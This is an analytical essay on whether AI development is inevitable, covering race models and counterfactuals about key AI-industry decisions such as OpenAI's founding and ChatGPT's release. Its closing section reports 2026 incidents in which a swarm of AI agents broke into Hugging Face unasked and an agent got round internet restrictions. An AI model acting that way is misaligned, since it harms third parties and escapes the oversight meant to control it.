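Differences tend to grow when people gain by joining the larger side, or when the smaller side's option disappears. Officials choosing between two rivals to lead a one-party state have reason to join the larger side, because backing the loser can end their careers. A small early lead may then decide the contest, even if most of the officials privately prefer the other candidate. Differences tend to fade when people judge for themselves and can still choose the less popular option, as in a secret ballot between familiar parties.

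Real politicians can have more influence than the early participants in Macy's experiment. Macy and colleagues note that many ordinary Republicans reversed their opinion of wage and price controls after President Nixon introduced them in 1971. But Nixon, unlike the experiment's randomly chosen early movers, had advisers, donors and an election to win, and another president under the same pressures might have done the same. The experiment therefore probably understates how far followers copy leaders and overstates how much chance determines what leaders do.

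The bacteria are a poorer guide to how often differences fade. Blount and colleagues note that natural selection has no clear counterpart in human history. Competition between states comes closest, but there are fewer than 200 states, and they rarely disappear. Each of Lenski's populations had also gone through billions of mutations by the time one of them could use citrate, whereas a government may get only one chance to settle a particular crisis. The citrate result applies more easily to history, because a political decision can have no visible effect for years and then make something else possible. For example, a law that lets a president rule by decree may matter little until someone wants to abuse it.

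Scientific discovery is probably more robust than most political outcomes, because whatever the first scientist missed is still there for the next one to find, whereas a peace offer may be gone by the time a more willing minister takes office. Civilisations that developed separately support predictions only about broad institutions over thousands of years. We have good reason to expect from them that large farming societies will often have rulers who collect taxes, but we can't use them to predict whether a particular ruler will start a war.

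## Is the course of AI fixed by technology and competition?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can change where AI is heading, because humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. Their main evidence is multiple discoveries and the similarities between isolated civilisations. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

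As premises and a conclusion, their argument is:

1. Technologies appear soon after their prerequisites exist, whoever is alive to invent them.
2. Societies can delay a technology that gives its users quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they cannot forgo it.
3. AI that fully replaces human workers will give such advantages.
4. Therefore societies will automate virtually all work, and people can only choose whether to hasten it.

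The argument also depends on the prerequisites for such AI existing one day. Barnett and colleagues say that a machine could in principle perform any task, which is reasonable but doesn't establish when such a machine could be built.

Their AI example for the first premise is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for a model of that level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later, in 2022.

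Falling prices help explain why such gaps can be short. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, so many more companies can afford to try it. But chip sales don't show that anyone wanted to gather enough chips in one place, and a single example can't show how often a technology goes unused, as the wheel largely did in Mesoamerica.

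Barnett and colleagues have to explain some apparent exceptions to the second premise. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but they think this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply electricity at nearly the same cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else could replace them and many countries built them anyway. They also cite older restrictions that failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s.

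They admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

Nuclear weapons are weaker evidence than they look. Only nine countries have them. Japan and Germany could have built them but did not, and South Africa dismantled its own. The second premise is therefore false if it means that every society has to adopt such a technology, but much more plausible if it means that somebody will. Suppose twenty companies and governments could each build a technology within a decade, and each has an 80% chance of not building it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them builds it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

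The third premise rests on a comparison between tools that help workers and machines that replace them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good reason to expect machines to fully replace workers in many jobs, though customers may still prefer people in some.

Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and people may be happier to automate other people's jobs if they believe somebody else would do it anyway. That interest is a good reason to check whether the examples are skewed towards bans that failed, but it doesn't make any of the premises false.

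### Three replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares the argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides beforehand who will go to hell. He thinks the argument excuses people for what they choose to build, as Berlin thought belief in historical inevitability did. Drago, who co-founded a start-up called Workshop Labs, wants companies to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

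He argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, tools for attacking computers need not come before tools for defending them. Governments also subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time total production doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, and paying for the early panels brought cheap solar power forward. Thirty more years of burning coal would have changed the outcome for the climate, even if, as Barnett and colleagues could reply, solar power would have become cheap eventually.

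Drago also says that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit anyone. This is less convincing, because Barnett and colleagues claim only to hasten full automation. As Plekhanov pointed out, a person's own efforts can help cause an inevitable event. But if a start-up can hasten full automation, a government can presumably delay it.

Drago's best objection is that nobody could prove the thesis wrong. If a society forgoes a technology, a determinist can say that the technology's advantages were not overwhelming after all. For example, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built up a huge programme. One could count biological weapons as a technology that most countries gave up, one that somebody was bound to keep, or one that was never decisive. Barnett and colleagues could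 answer Drago by listing in advance the technologies they expect nobody to forgo, with a date for each.

Another critic, Ilija Lichkovski, argues that a few decisions have most of the influence on history, and cites Petrov and Arkhipov. This matters because the effects of many decisions cancel out only if none is much larger than the rest. Suppose a hundred unrelated decisions each move the arrival of some technology by a month, earlier or later at random. The total shift will typically be about ten months. If one of them moves it by five years instead, the total will typically be about five years, nearly all of it from that decision. Even then, the decision changes only when the technology arrives. To affect whether it arrives at all, a decision would have to block every later attempt, as one that caused a nuclear war might.

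The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's capacity to coordinate as fixed. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks better institutions and technology could change this. The 1% figure in the example of the twenty companies and governments depended on each deciding separately. If there were a 30% chance that all twenty would join and keep an agreement to hold back, the chance of them all holding back would be at least 30%. Coordination on that scale could take longer to develop than advanced AI. But an agreement might need only the few countries and companies able to build the most advanced systems.

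### When competition makes a technology hard to resist

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more careful version of technological determinism, arguing that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. People inside one company or country have a lot of choice over a few years about which technologies to build and how to use them. But military and economic competition leaves fewer options over longer periods and across many societies, much as Waltz thought competition makes states behave alike.

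Competition has this effect only if a society has rivals, the technology helps against them, and there is enough time for societies that reject it to fail or copy the winners. In Japan, for example, gun-making declined after the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early seventeenth century, because the rulers had no serious rivals at home and little contact with foreign powers. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

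*Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how states adopted technology over two hundred years, supports part of Dafoe's account. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This finding concerns how quickly countries adopt existing technologies, so it doesn't show that they could never agree to refuse one. It also suggests that the pressure to adopt varies with the distribution of power.

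### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models the competitive pressure as a game between two countries. Both are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing what the other has chosen.

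The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The higher chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country loses c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too.

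The table shows one country's expected payoff, using invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.2 for x. With these values, the improved chance of being first is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24.

| Shared cost c | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

When the harm from acceleration is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get by keeping to the baseline pace. When the harm is 40, a country prefers the baseline pace if it expects its rival to do the same, but still accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that countries need to agree on how dangerous acceleration is and be able to check what each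 other is doing.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away and the returns from going slowly are high, because a country that breaks an agreement may face many years of retaliation before anyone reaches AGI.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so their model can't show that AGI is inevitable. In the repeated version, they also assume that the chance of AGI arriving in each round doesn't depend on how fast the countries go, so racing affects which country gets AGI but not when it arrives. They acknowledge both simplifications.

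Another assumption is that both countries suffer the loss even if the careful one develops AGI first. Suppose instead that they suffer it only if an accelerating country wins. With the same figures and a loss above 120, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced, because accelerating would mean giving up its 20% chance of developing AGI safely.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The one-round RAND model leaves out this effect on opponents because its countries choose at the same time.

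### A race between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models companies instead of countries. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety reduces the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

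If the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

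For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, but has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 300. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If others will build it anyway, a company that stays out can expect −90. A company that joins and has a one in five chance of winning can expect −90 + 0.2 × 70 = −76, so it joins. (This assumes that one more company doesn't add to the danger. If it does, staying out becomes more attractive.)

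More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each can invest more in both safety and speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A company that can convincingly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

These results depend on the assumption that companies trade speed against safety from a limited budget. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, made different assumptions and found that additional competitors reduced recklessness. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable.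 Replacing the most reckless leader could therefore change what everyone does, but replacing a cautious leader with a more cautious one would have no effect.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add the option of stopping. They begin with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who would both have preferred a pause if all their competitors joined, though Amodei thought an agreement would be hard to enforce. In the model, two companies advance a technology that becomes no safer as it improves. Each can stop for good at any time, but the danger ends only when both have stopped.

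If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race lasts only a limited time. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race forever, and an endless race is certain to lead to disaster. They may also race forever if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt a company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. But the companies can avoid an endless race when monitoring is fast enough and they trust each other enough.

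### Whether, when, by whom and how safely

Someone who says that the course of AI is fixed could mean that people are bound to build advanced AI, that they will do so by a certain date, that a particular company or country will be first, or that the result will be safe or dangerous. The essay and the two main models treat these outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Barnett and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
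|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone builds advanced AI | Inevitable | Certain by assumption | Companies race even when the expected value is negative |
| When | People can hasten or delay it | Racing has no effect | Sooner if companies have more resources |
| By whom | Not discussed | Chance, but acceleration helps | Chance, but speed helps |
| How safely | Not discussed | More dangerous if either country accelerates | Depends on the number of companies, their resources and policy |

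The determinist case is strongest on the question of whether anyone will build advanced AI, because one willing builder is enough and any restraint has to last. If there were a 10% chance each year that somebody would build it once it became feasible, the chance of that happening within fifty years would be over 99%. If a treaty cut the yearly chance to 1%, the fifty-year chance would still be about 39%. That is a large reduction, but it depends on governments enforcing the treaty for decades.

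Barnett and colleagues accept that people can affect when full automation arrives, and they want it soon, partly because it could lead to cures that extend billions of lives. If a few years matter that much for medicine, they could also matter for testing dangerous systems or preparing for mass unemployment. Delaying automation would therefore be an important outcome, whether good or bad.

Cases of simultaneous invention suggest that who builds a technology first can depend on very little. Barnett and colleagues note that Alexander Graham Bell's application for a telephone patent was the fifth that the patent office recorded on 14 February 1876, while Elisha Gray's competing claim was the thirty-ninth. Somebody was clearly about to patent the telephone, but a few hours may have helped decide who did. The result mattered mostly to the inventors and their investors, but who develops AGI first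 could matter to everyone if the first company or country to do so gains a large and lasting advantage.

Safety is probably the least fixed of the four. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize from a self-described technodeterminist, compares how British colonies became independent. Britain was too small to keep its empire forever, but the United States won independence quickly, Canada and Australia gained it gradually, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The comparison shows that people can correctly predict where a process will end while knowing very little about how many will die on the way. Because the colonies differed in many other ways, it can't show how much any leader could have changed these outcomes.

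## Which decisions in the AI industry changed what followed?

Even if advanced AI was always coming, it may not have had to come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies owe their positions partly to five decisions. Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014. A group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI in 2015. Several of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

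To judge each decision, we need to know who made it, what else they could realistically have done, and who would have acted if they hadn't. The decision may have affected when AI arrived, who led the industry, or how people developed the technology. As with the telephone, a decision can change who comes first while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit. In 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the court heard about Brockman's private journal, text messages and emails, and the jury sided with Altman. The jury was judging Musk's legal claims, so its verdict doesn't show whose decisions mattered. The witnesses also had a lot to gain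 or lose. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit. The witnesses' emails from 2015 are therefore better evidence than their testimony about that year eleven years later.

*The AGI Chronicles*, the journalist Kevin Roose's 2026 book on the race to build AGI, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders, according to Porchlight Books. Insiders can explain why they acted, but they usually know much less about who would have acted in their place.

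### Google buys DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis had other options, because Facebook also wanted the company. Elon Musk, an early investor, tried to put together a rival offer because he didn't trust Google's co-founder Larry Page with the technology.

DeepMind could also have stayed independent, but it would have struggled to pay for its research. It lost more than £450 million in 2018 and again in 2019, and few investors would have covered losses like that for a company with hardly any products. The most likely alternative was therefore a sale to Facebook, which had just opened an AI laboratory and could afford another.

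If Facebook had owned DeepMind, most of the same people would probably have done similar work. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 its AlphaFold program largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes. Facebook might have been less patient with research that earned nothing, though its own laboratory also published a lot of basic science.

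Buying DeepMind extended a lead Google already had, and Google would have remained strong without it. Google had another AI group, Google Brain, and in 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

The purchase therefore probably had more effect on who led than on when the technology arrived. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence at best, because the purchase may also have had a large indirect effect by alarming the people who founded OpenAI.

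### The founding of OpenAI

Altman proposed the idea to Musk in a 25 May 2015 email that later became evidence in the lawsuit. He had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world but pay its staff like a start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

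At the trial, according to Quartz (2026), Musk described OpenAI as originally his idea. He may well have thought of it too, since he had tried to keep DeepMind away from Google. But in the surviving exchange Altman makes the proposal, at a time when neither man had any reason to fight over the credit.

The plan also depended on persuading researchers to leave good jobs. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, where he became chief scientist. He would probably have stayed at Google if OpenAI had not existed.

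Musk's money may have been easier to replace. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes OpenAI as a nonprofit that Musk primarily funded at the start. OpenAI said in 2024 that he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Both accounts can be true if much of the other donors' money came later.

Nobody else seems to have been planning a similar laboratory in 2015, so without OpenAI there would probably have been no such laboratory. Google would then have employed an even larger share of the best researchers. Google had invented the transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI, yet OpenAI was the first to build a language model as large as GPT-3, in 2020. Google published models of similar size over the next two years, but it might have taken longer without GPT-3 as an example.

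OpenAI's founders weren't planning any of this in 2015, though. In its early years, OpenAI trained programs to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to manipulate blocks. Its success with language models came from later choices by people the founders had brought together.

One of those later choices was to refuse Musk control of OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he also said Musk wanted that control to pass to his children. Altman had an obvious reason to say so, but Brockman and Sutskever had written to Musk in September 2017 that the structure he proposed could end with him having absolute control over AGI. Musk left the board in 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year. If Brockman and Sutskever had given in, OpenAI might now be part of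 Tesla.

We can be highly confident that the founding of OpenAI changed who led the industry. It probably also brought large language models forward by a year or more, but we can be only moderately confident of this, because Google might have built them sooner than it did if it had kept people like Sutskever.

### The departure that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei led much of OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and seven of the group founded Anthropic.

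Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed with him that larger models would keep getting better. His group was also convinced that such an important technology had to be built properly, and that this would be hard because the models are so unpredictable.

Other accounts add less noble reasons. An article in To Vima mentions rivalry over power and credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* describes an early argument over whether OpenAI could one day sell AGI to governments. Amodei found the idea unacceptable and Brockman did not. But the article also says Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models and felt left out when he missed a meeting with Barack Obama.

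How easily OpenAI could have kept Amodei depends on why he left. If the disagreement was only about safety, OpenAI would have had to change its plans. If it was partly about credit, a better title and an invitation to meet Obama might have kept him for another year.

According to a summary of Roose's book in Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, Amodei also considered joining DeepMind, whose safety research he admired. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who studied how models improve with scale, suggested that they start a company instead. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, Kaplan's suggestion may have given Google another rival instead of a much stronger research team.

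Anthropic soon became important in its own right. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue that year. The group's members could not all have had the same influence inside DeepMind, where Hassabis was already in charge.

Anthropic also changed how companies develop AI. In a Fortune (2023) interview, Amodei contrasted Anthropic's "constitutional AI" with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers and pick the better one. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and a model replaces people in some of the comparisons. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger precautions for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google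 DeepMind did so the next spring.

Amodei thinks this kind of influence justifies being in the race. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his argument that by building the technology responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He adds that this works only for a company at the frontier. Some of this change might have happened without Anthropic. An independent group that tested models for dangerous abilities had been promoting such safety policies, and the British government asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023.

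The departures could have delayed AGI or brought it forward. OpenAI lost the leaders of GPT-3, which may have slowed it down. But the industry gained a competitor, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and more dangerously.

The departure almost certainly changed who led. It probably also caused particular training methods and safety policies to spread sooner than they otherwise would have. There isn't enough evidence to judge whether it brought advanced AI nearer.

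### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and few people at the company expected it to be so popular. OpenAI had finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, that August. If it had held ChatGPT back, the most likely replacement would have been its own GPT-4 chatbot a few months later.

It is harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had not released a chatbot. Google had one called LaMDA but worried about its mistakes and offered the public only limited demonstrations. Anthropic had one called Claude. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had opened a chatbot to Americans in August 2022 without causing much excitement, and a start-up, Character.AI, had opened one in September.

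The advance that OpenAI's release gave to the boom in chatbots is the time until a rival would have released something comparable. Suppose, with invented figures, that this would have taken 6 months with a probability of 0.7, and 24 months with a probability of 0.3. The expected advance is then

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 24 = 4.2 + 7.2 = 11.4 months

Almost two-thirds of this estimate comes from the less likely case, a two-year wait. Putting the chance of that wait at 10% would give 7.8 months, and putting it at 50% would give 15. The most useful evidence would therefore be on how long Google and the others would have stayed cautious. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but it was hurrying to catch up, so the date is weak evidence of what Google would have done without ChatGPT.

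Anthropic could have released a chatbot first, but Amodei held Claude back. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that staff debated on Slack whether to release it, and that some feared other companies would respond by rushing out chatbots with less testing.

In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei says that "probably the world gained a few months" because Anthropic held Claude back, and that the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. His estimate roughly matches the three to five months between the summer and ChatGPT's release. But that is an upper limit on the delay, because a little-known start-up might not have set off a race by releasing Claude. Amodei also benefits from the story that his company gave up money for safety. Vox's *The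 $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* confirms that only users Anthropic had approved could try the first Claude, but doesn't establish why.

Roose gives some support to Amodei's account of his motives. He told CBS News, in *Kevin Roose on AI*, that Amodei's scientific hero is the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret and, when that failed, urged the United States to build the bomb before the Nazis did. Amodei likewise first held Claude back, then joined the race once ChatGPT had started it.

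His restraint may have achieved less than he hoped. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped start the race by building Claude, even though it kept Claude private.

The release of ChatGPT very probably brought the public boom in AI forward, most likely by several months and possibly by more than a year. It also very likely gave OpenAI the lead in consumer AI, since ChatGPT became the name most people knew. Anthropic's decision probably delayed the boom by a few months at most.

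### Whether computing power or ideas held AI back

Bringing chatbots forward by a year may bring advanced AI forward by more or less than a year, depending on what was holding developers back. If they lacked the idea of training much larger models, or didn't believe in it, a company that proved it worked could save everyone years. But if they lacked computing power, they would still have had to wait for the chips.

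As a simple model, suppose a system arrives as soon as developers have both the idea and enough affordable computing power, so that

arrival = the later of (year of the idea, year of the computing power)

Suppose also that OpenAI convinced people in 2020 that larger models were worth building, and that without OpenAI they would have realised this in 2023. These dates, like those in the table, are invented.

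| Enough computing power becomes affordable | Arrival with OpenAI | Arrival without OpenAI | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years |
| 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 1 year |
| 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | None |

OpenAI therefore makes a large difference to systems that people could already afford to build, but none to a system that depends on chips not available until 2030.

In the last row, computing power becomes affordable on the same date whatever companies do, which is probably wrong. Investors pay for more chips and data centres when chatbots are popular. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's spending commitments come to almost $800 billion over the next decade, and lenders and investors would probably not have provided money on that scale before ChatGPT. If this investment made enough computing power affordable in 2030 instead of 2033, OpenAI would have brought the advanced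 system forward by three years after all.

Ideas, or at least the willingness to bet on them, seem to have been scarce around 2020. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not share its leaders' belief in larger models. Google could easily have afforded to train a model like GPT-3 but did not do so first. However, Andrews argues in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* that several companies knew years before ChatGPT that larger models would work, and that the proof was in published papers. His article is on a software firm's blog, and such proof is easier to recognise in hindsight. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power for GPT-4 became available about two years before OpenAI trained it. On that estimate, ideas could have changed the timing, but only by a couple of years.

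In years of argument on internet forums about AI safety, critics have said that warnings about superintelligence inspired the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI to try to build it. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* extends the complaint to eight people who worked at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. It argues that they sped up AI by developing and releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that Anthropic has made no safety breakthrough that could justify this. Its author admits that leaving out Anthropic's positive contributions feels unfair, and the post doesn't estimate how soon others would have done the same work.

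A common defence of scaling early is that somebody else would have discovered it later, when it would have been more dangerous. In one imagined timeline, nobody takes AGI seriously, so DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories sell language models as dull office software, and the public first notices them in 2025. Companies then realise that larger models are much better, and by 2027 they are spending billions of dollars to train them on chips far better than those of 2020. Progress starts later but goes faster, so the world ends up in roughly the same place at roughly the same time, but less prepared because few people have thought about safety.

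This scenario is explicitly a story, not evidence, but it makes one argument worth taking seriously, that a late start can leave a large stock of unused computing power, so progress is more sudden once somebody uses it. In the simple model above, everything people could have built by 2023 would arrive at once in that year.

But the scenario also assumes that European regulators push ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, into licensing its technology to other firms during the pandemic. The absence of worries over AI safety wouldn't cause that, and without the licensing there might be too few chips for such a rapid catch-up. Because the scenario removes three companies and several influential thinkers together, which is far more than a minimal rewrite of history, it can't show what any one decision changed.

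It also assumes that companies with no interest in safety would have had little desire to train models on people's preferences, but they would have had a good commercial reason to do so. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The quiet timeline is a reasonable objection to the assumption that AI without OpenAI would have developed more slowly but otherwise in the same way. It doesn't establish that OpenAI made things safer. The decisions made between 2015 and 2022 seem to have brought advanced AI somewhat nearer, mainly because ChatGPT attracted so much money for chips, though this is a low-confidence judgment.

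### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. The other two were Altman and Brockman, so if any of the four had refused, there would have been no majority.

Sutskever, one of the four, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed at the trial that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that there was no single cause, and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman said there had been misunderstandings, and ABC7 News quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive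 the board."

The directors could realistically have waited to fire Altman until they had a successor and could explain themselves in public. At the time they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors who asked what he had done wrong couldn't find out, and many assumed the board had no good reason.

Over the next few days the board looked for a new chief executive. The Information reported that the board had approached four people, including Amodei, whom it also asked about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed the merger talks at the trial. He had said in an earlier deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea, and that he understood it had failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger doesn't seem to have come close to happening, but it would have put Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years before and combined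 two of the leading competitors.

Meanwhile, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them admired Altman. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

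The board was in much the same position as Plekhanov's Mirabeau. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not use it without losing the people who made the company worth controlling. If it had refused to reinstate him, Altman would probably have led most of the same researchers at Microsoft. Legal work and the move to new computer systems would have delayed them by some months, and Microsoft would have become the leading AI company.

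Because Altman returned so quickly, his dismissal probably had little effect on when advanced AI will arrive (moderate confidence). It had a clearer effect on who controlled OpenAI. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted for the dismissal, lost their seats on the board. Sutskever left the company the following May and founded a competitor. The nonprofit's directors still had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but Altman's return had shown that another dismissal was likely to be reversed.

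## Do today's AI company leaders and governments make a difference?

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The heads of the main AI companies were soon responding to the same events, and often to each other, which makes them easier to compare than most leaders.

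### What company leaders said and did

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a stronger swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

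Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to TimesLIVE, he said competition and legal liability already gave each company enough reason to act safely on its own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, saw no need for new rules.

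The companies' actions differed less than their leaders' statements. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in August in part of OpenAI's training, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. After an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). Zuckerberg had argued against a coordinated slowdown, but Meta also held back a model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026).

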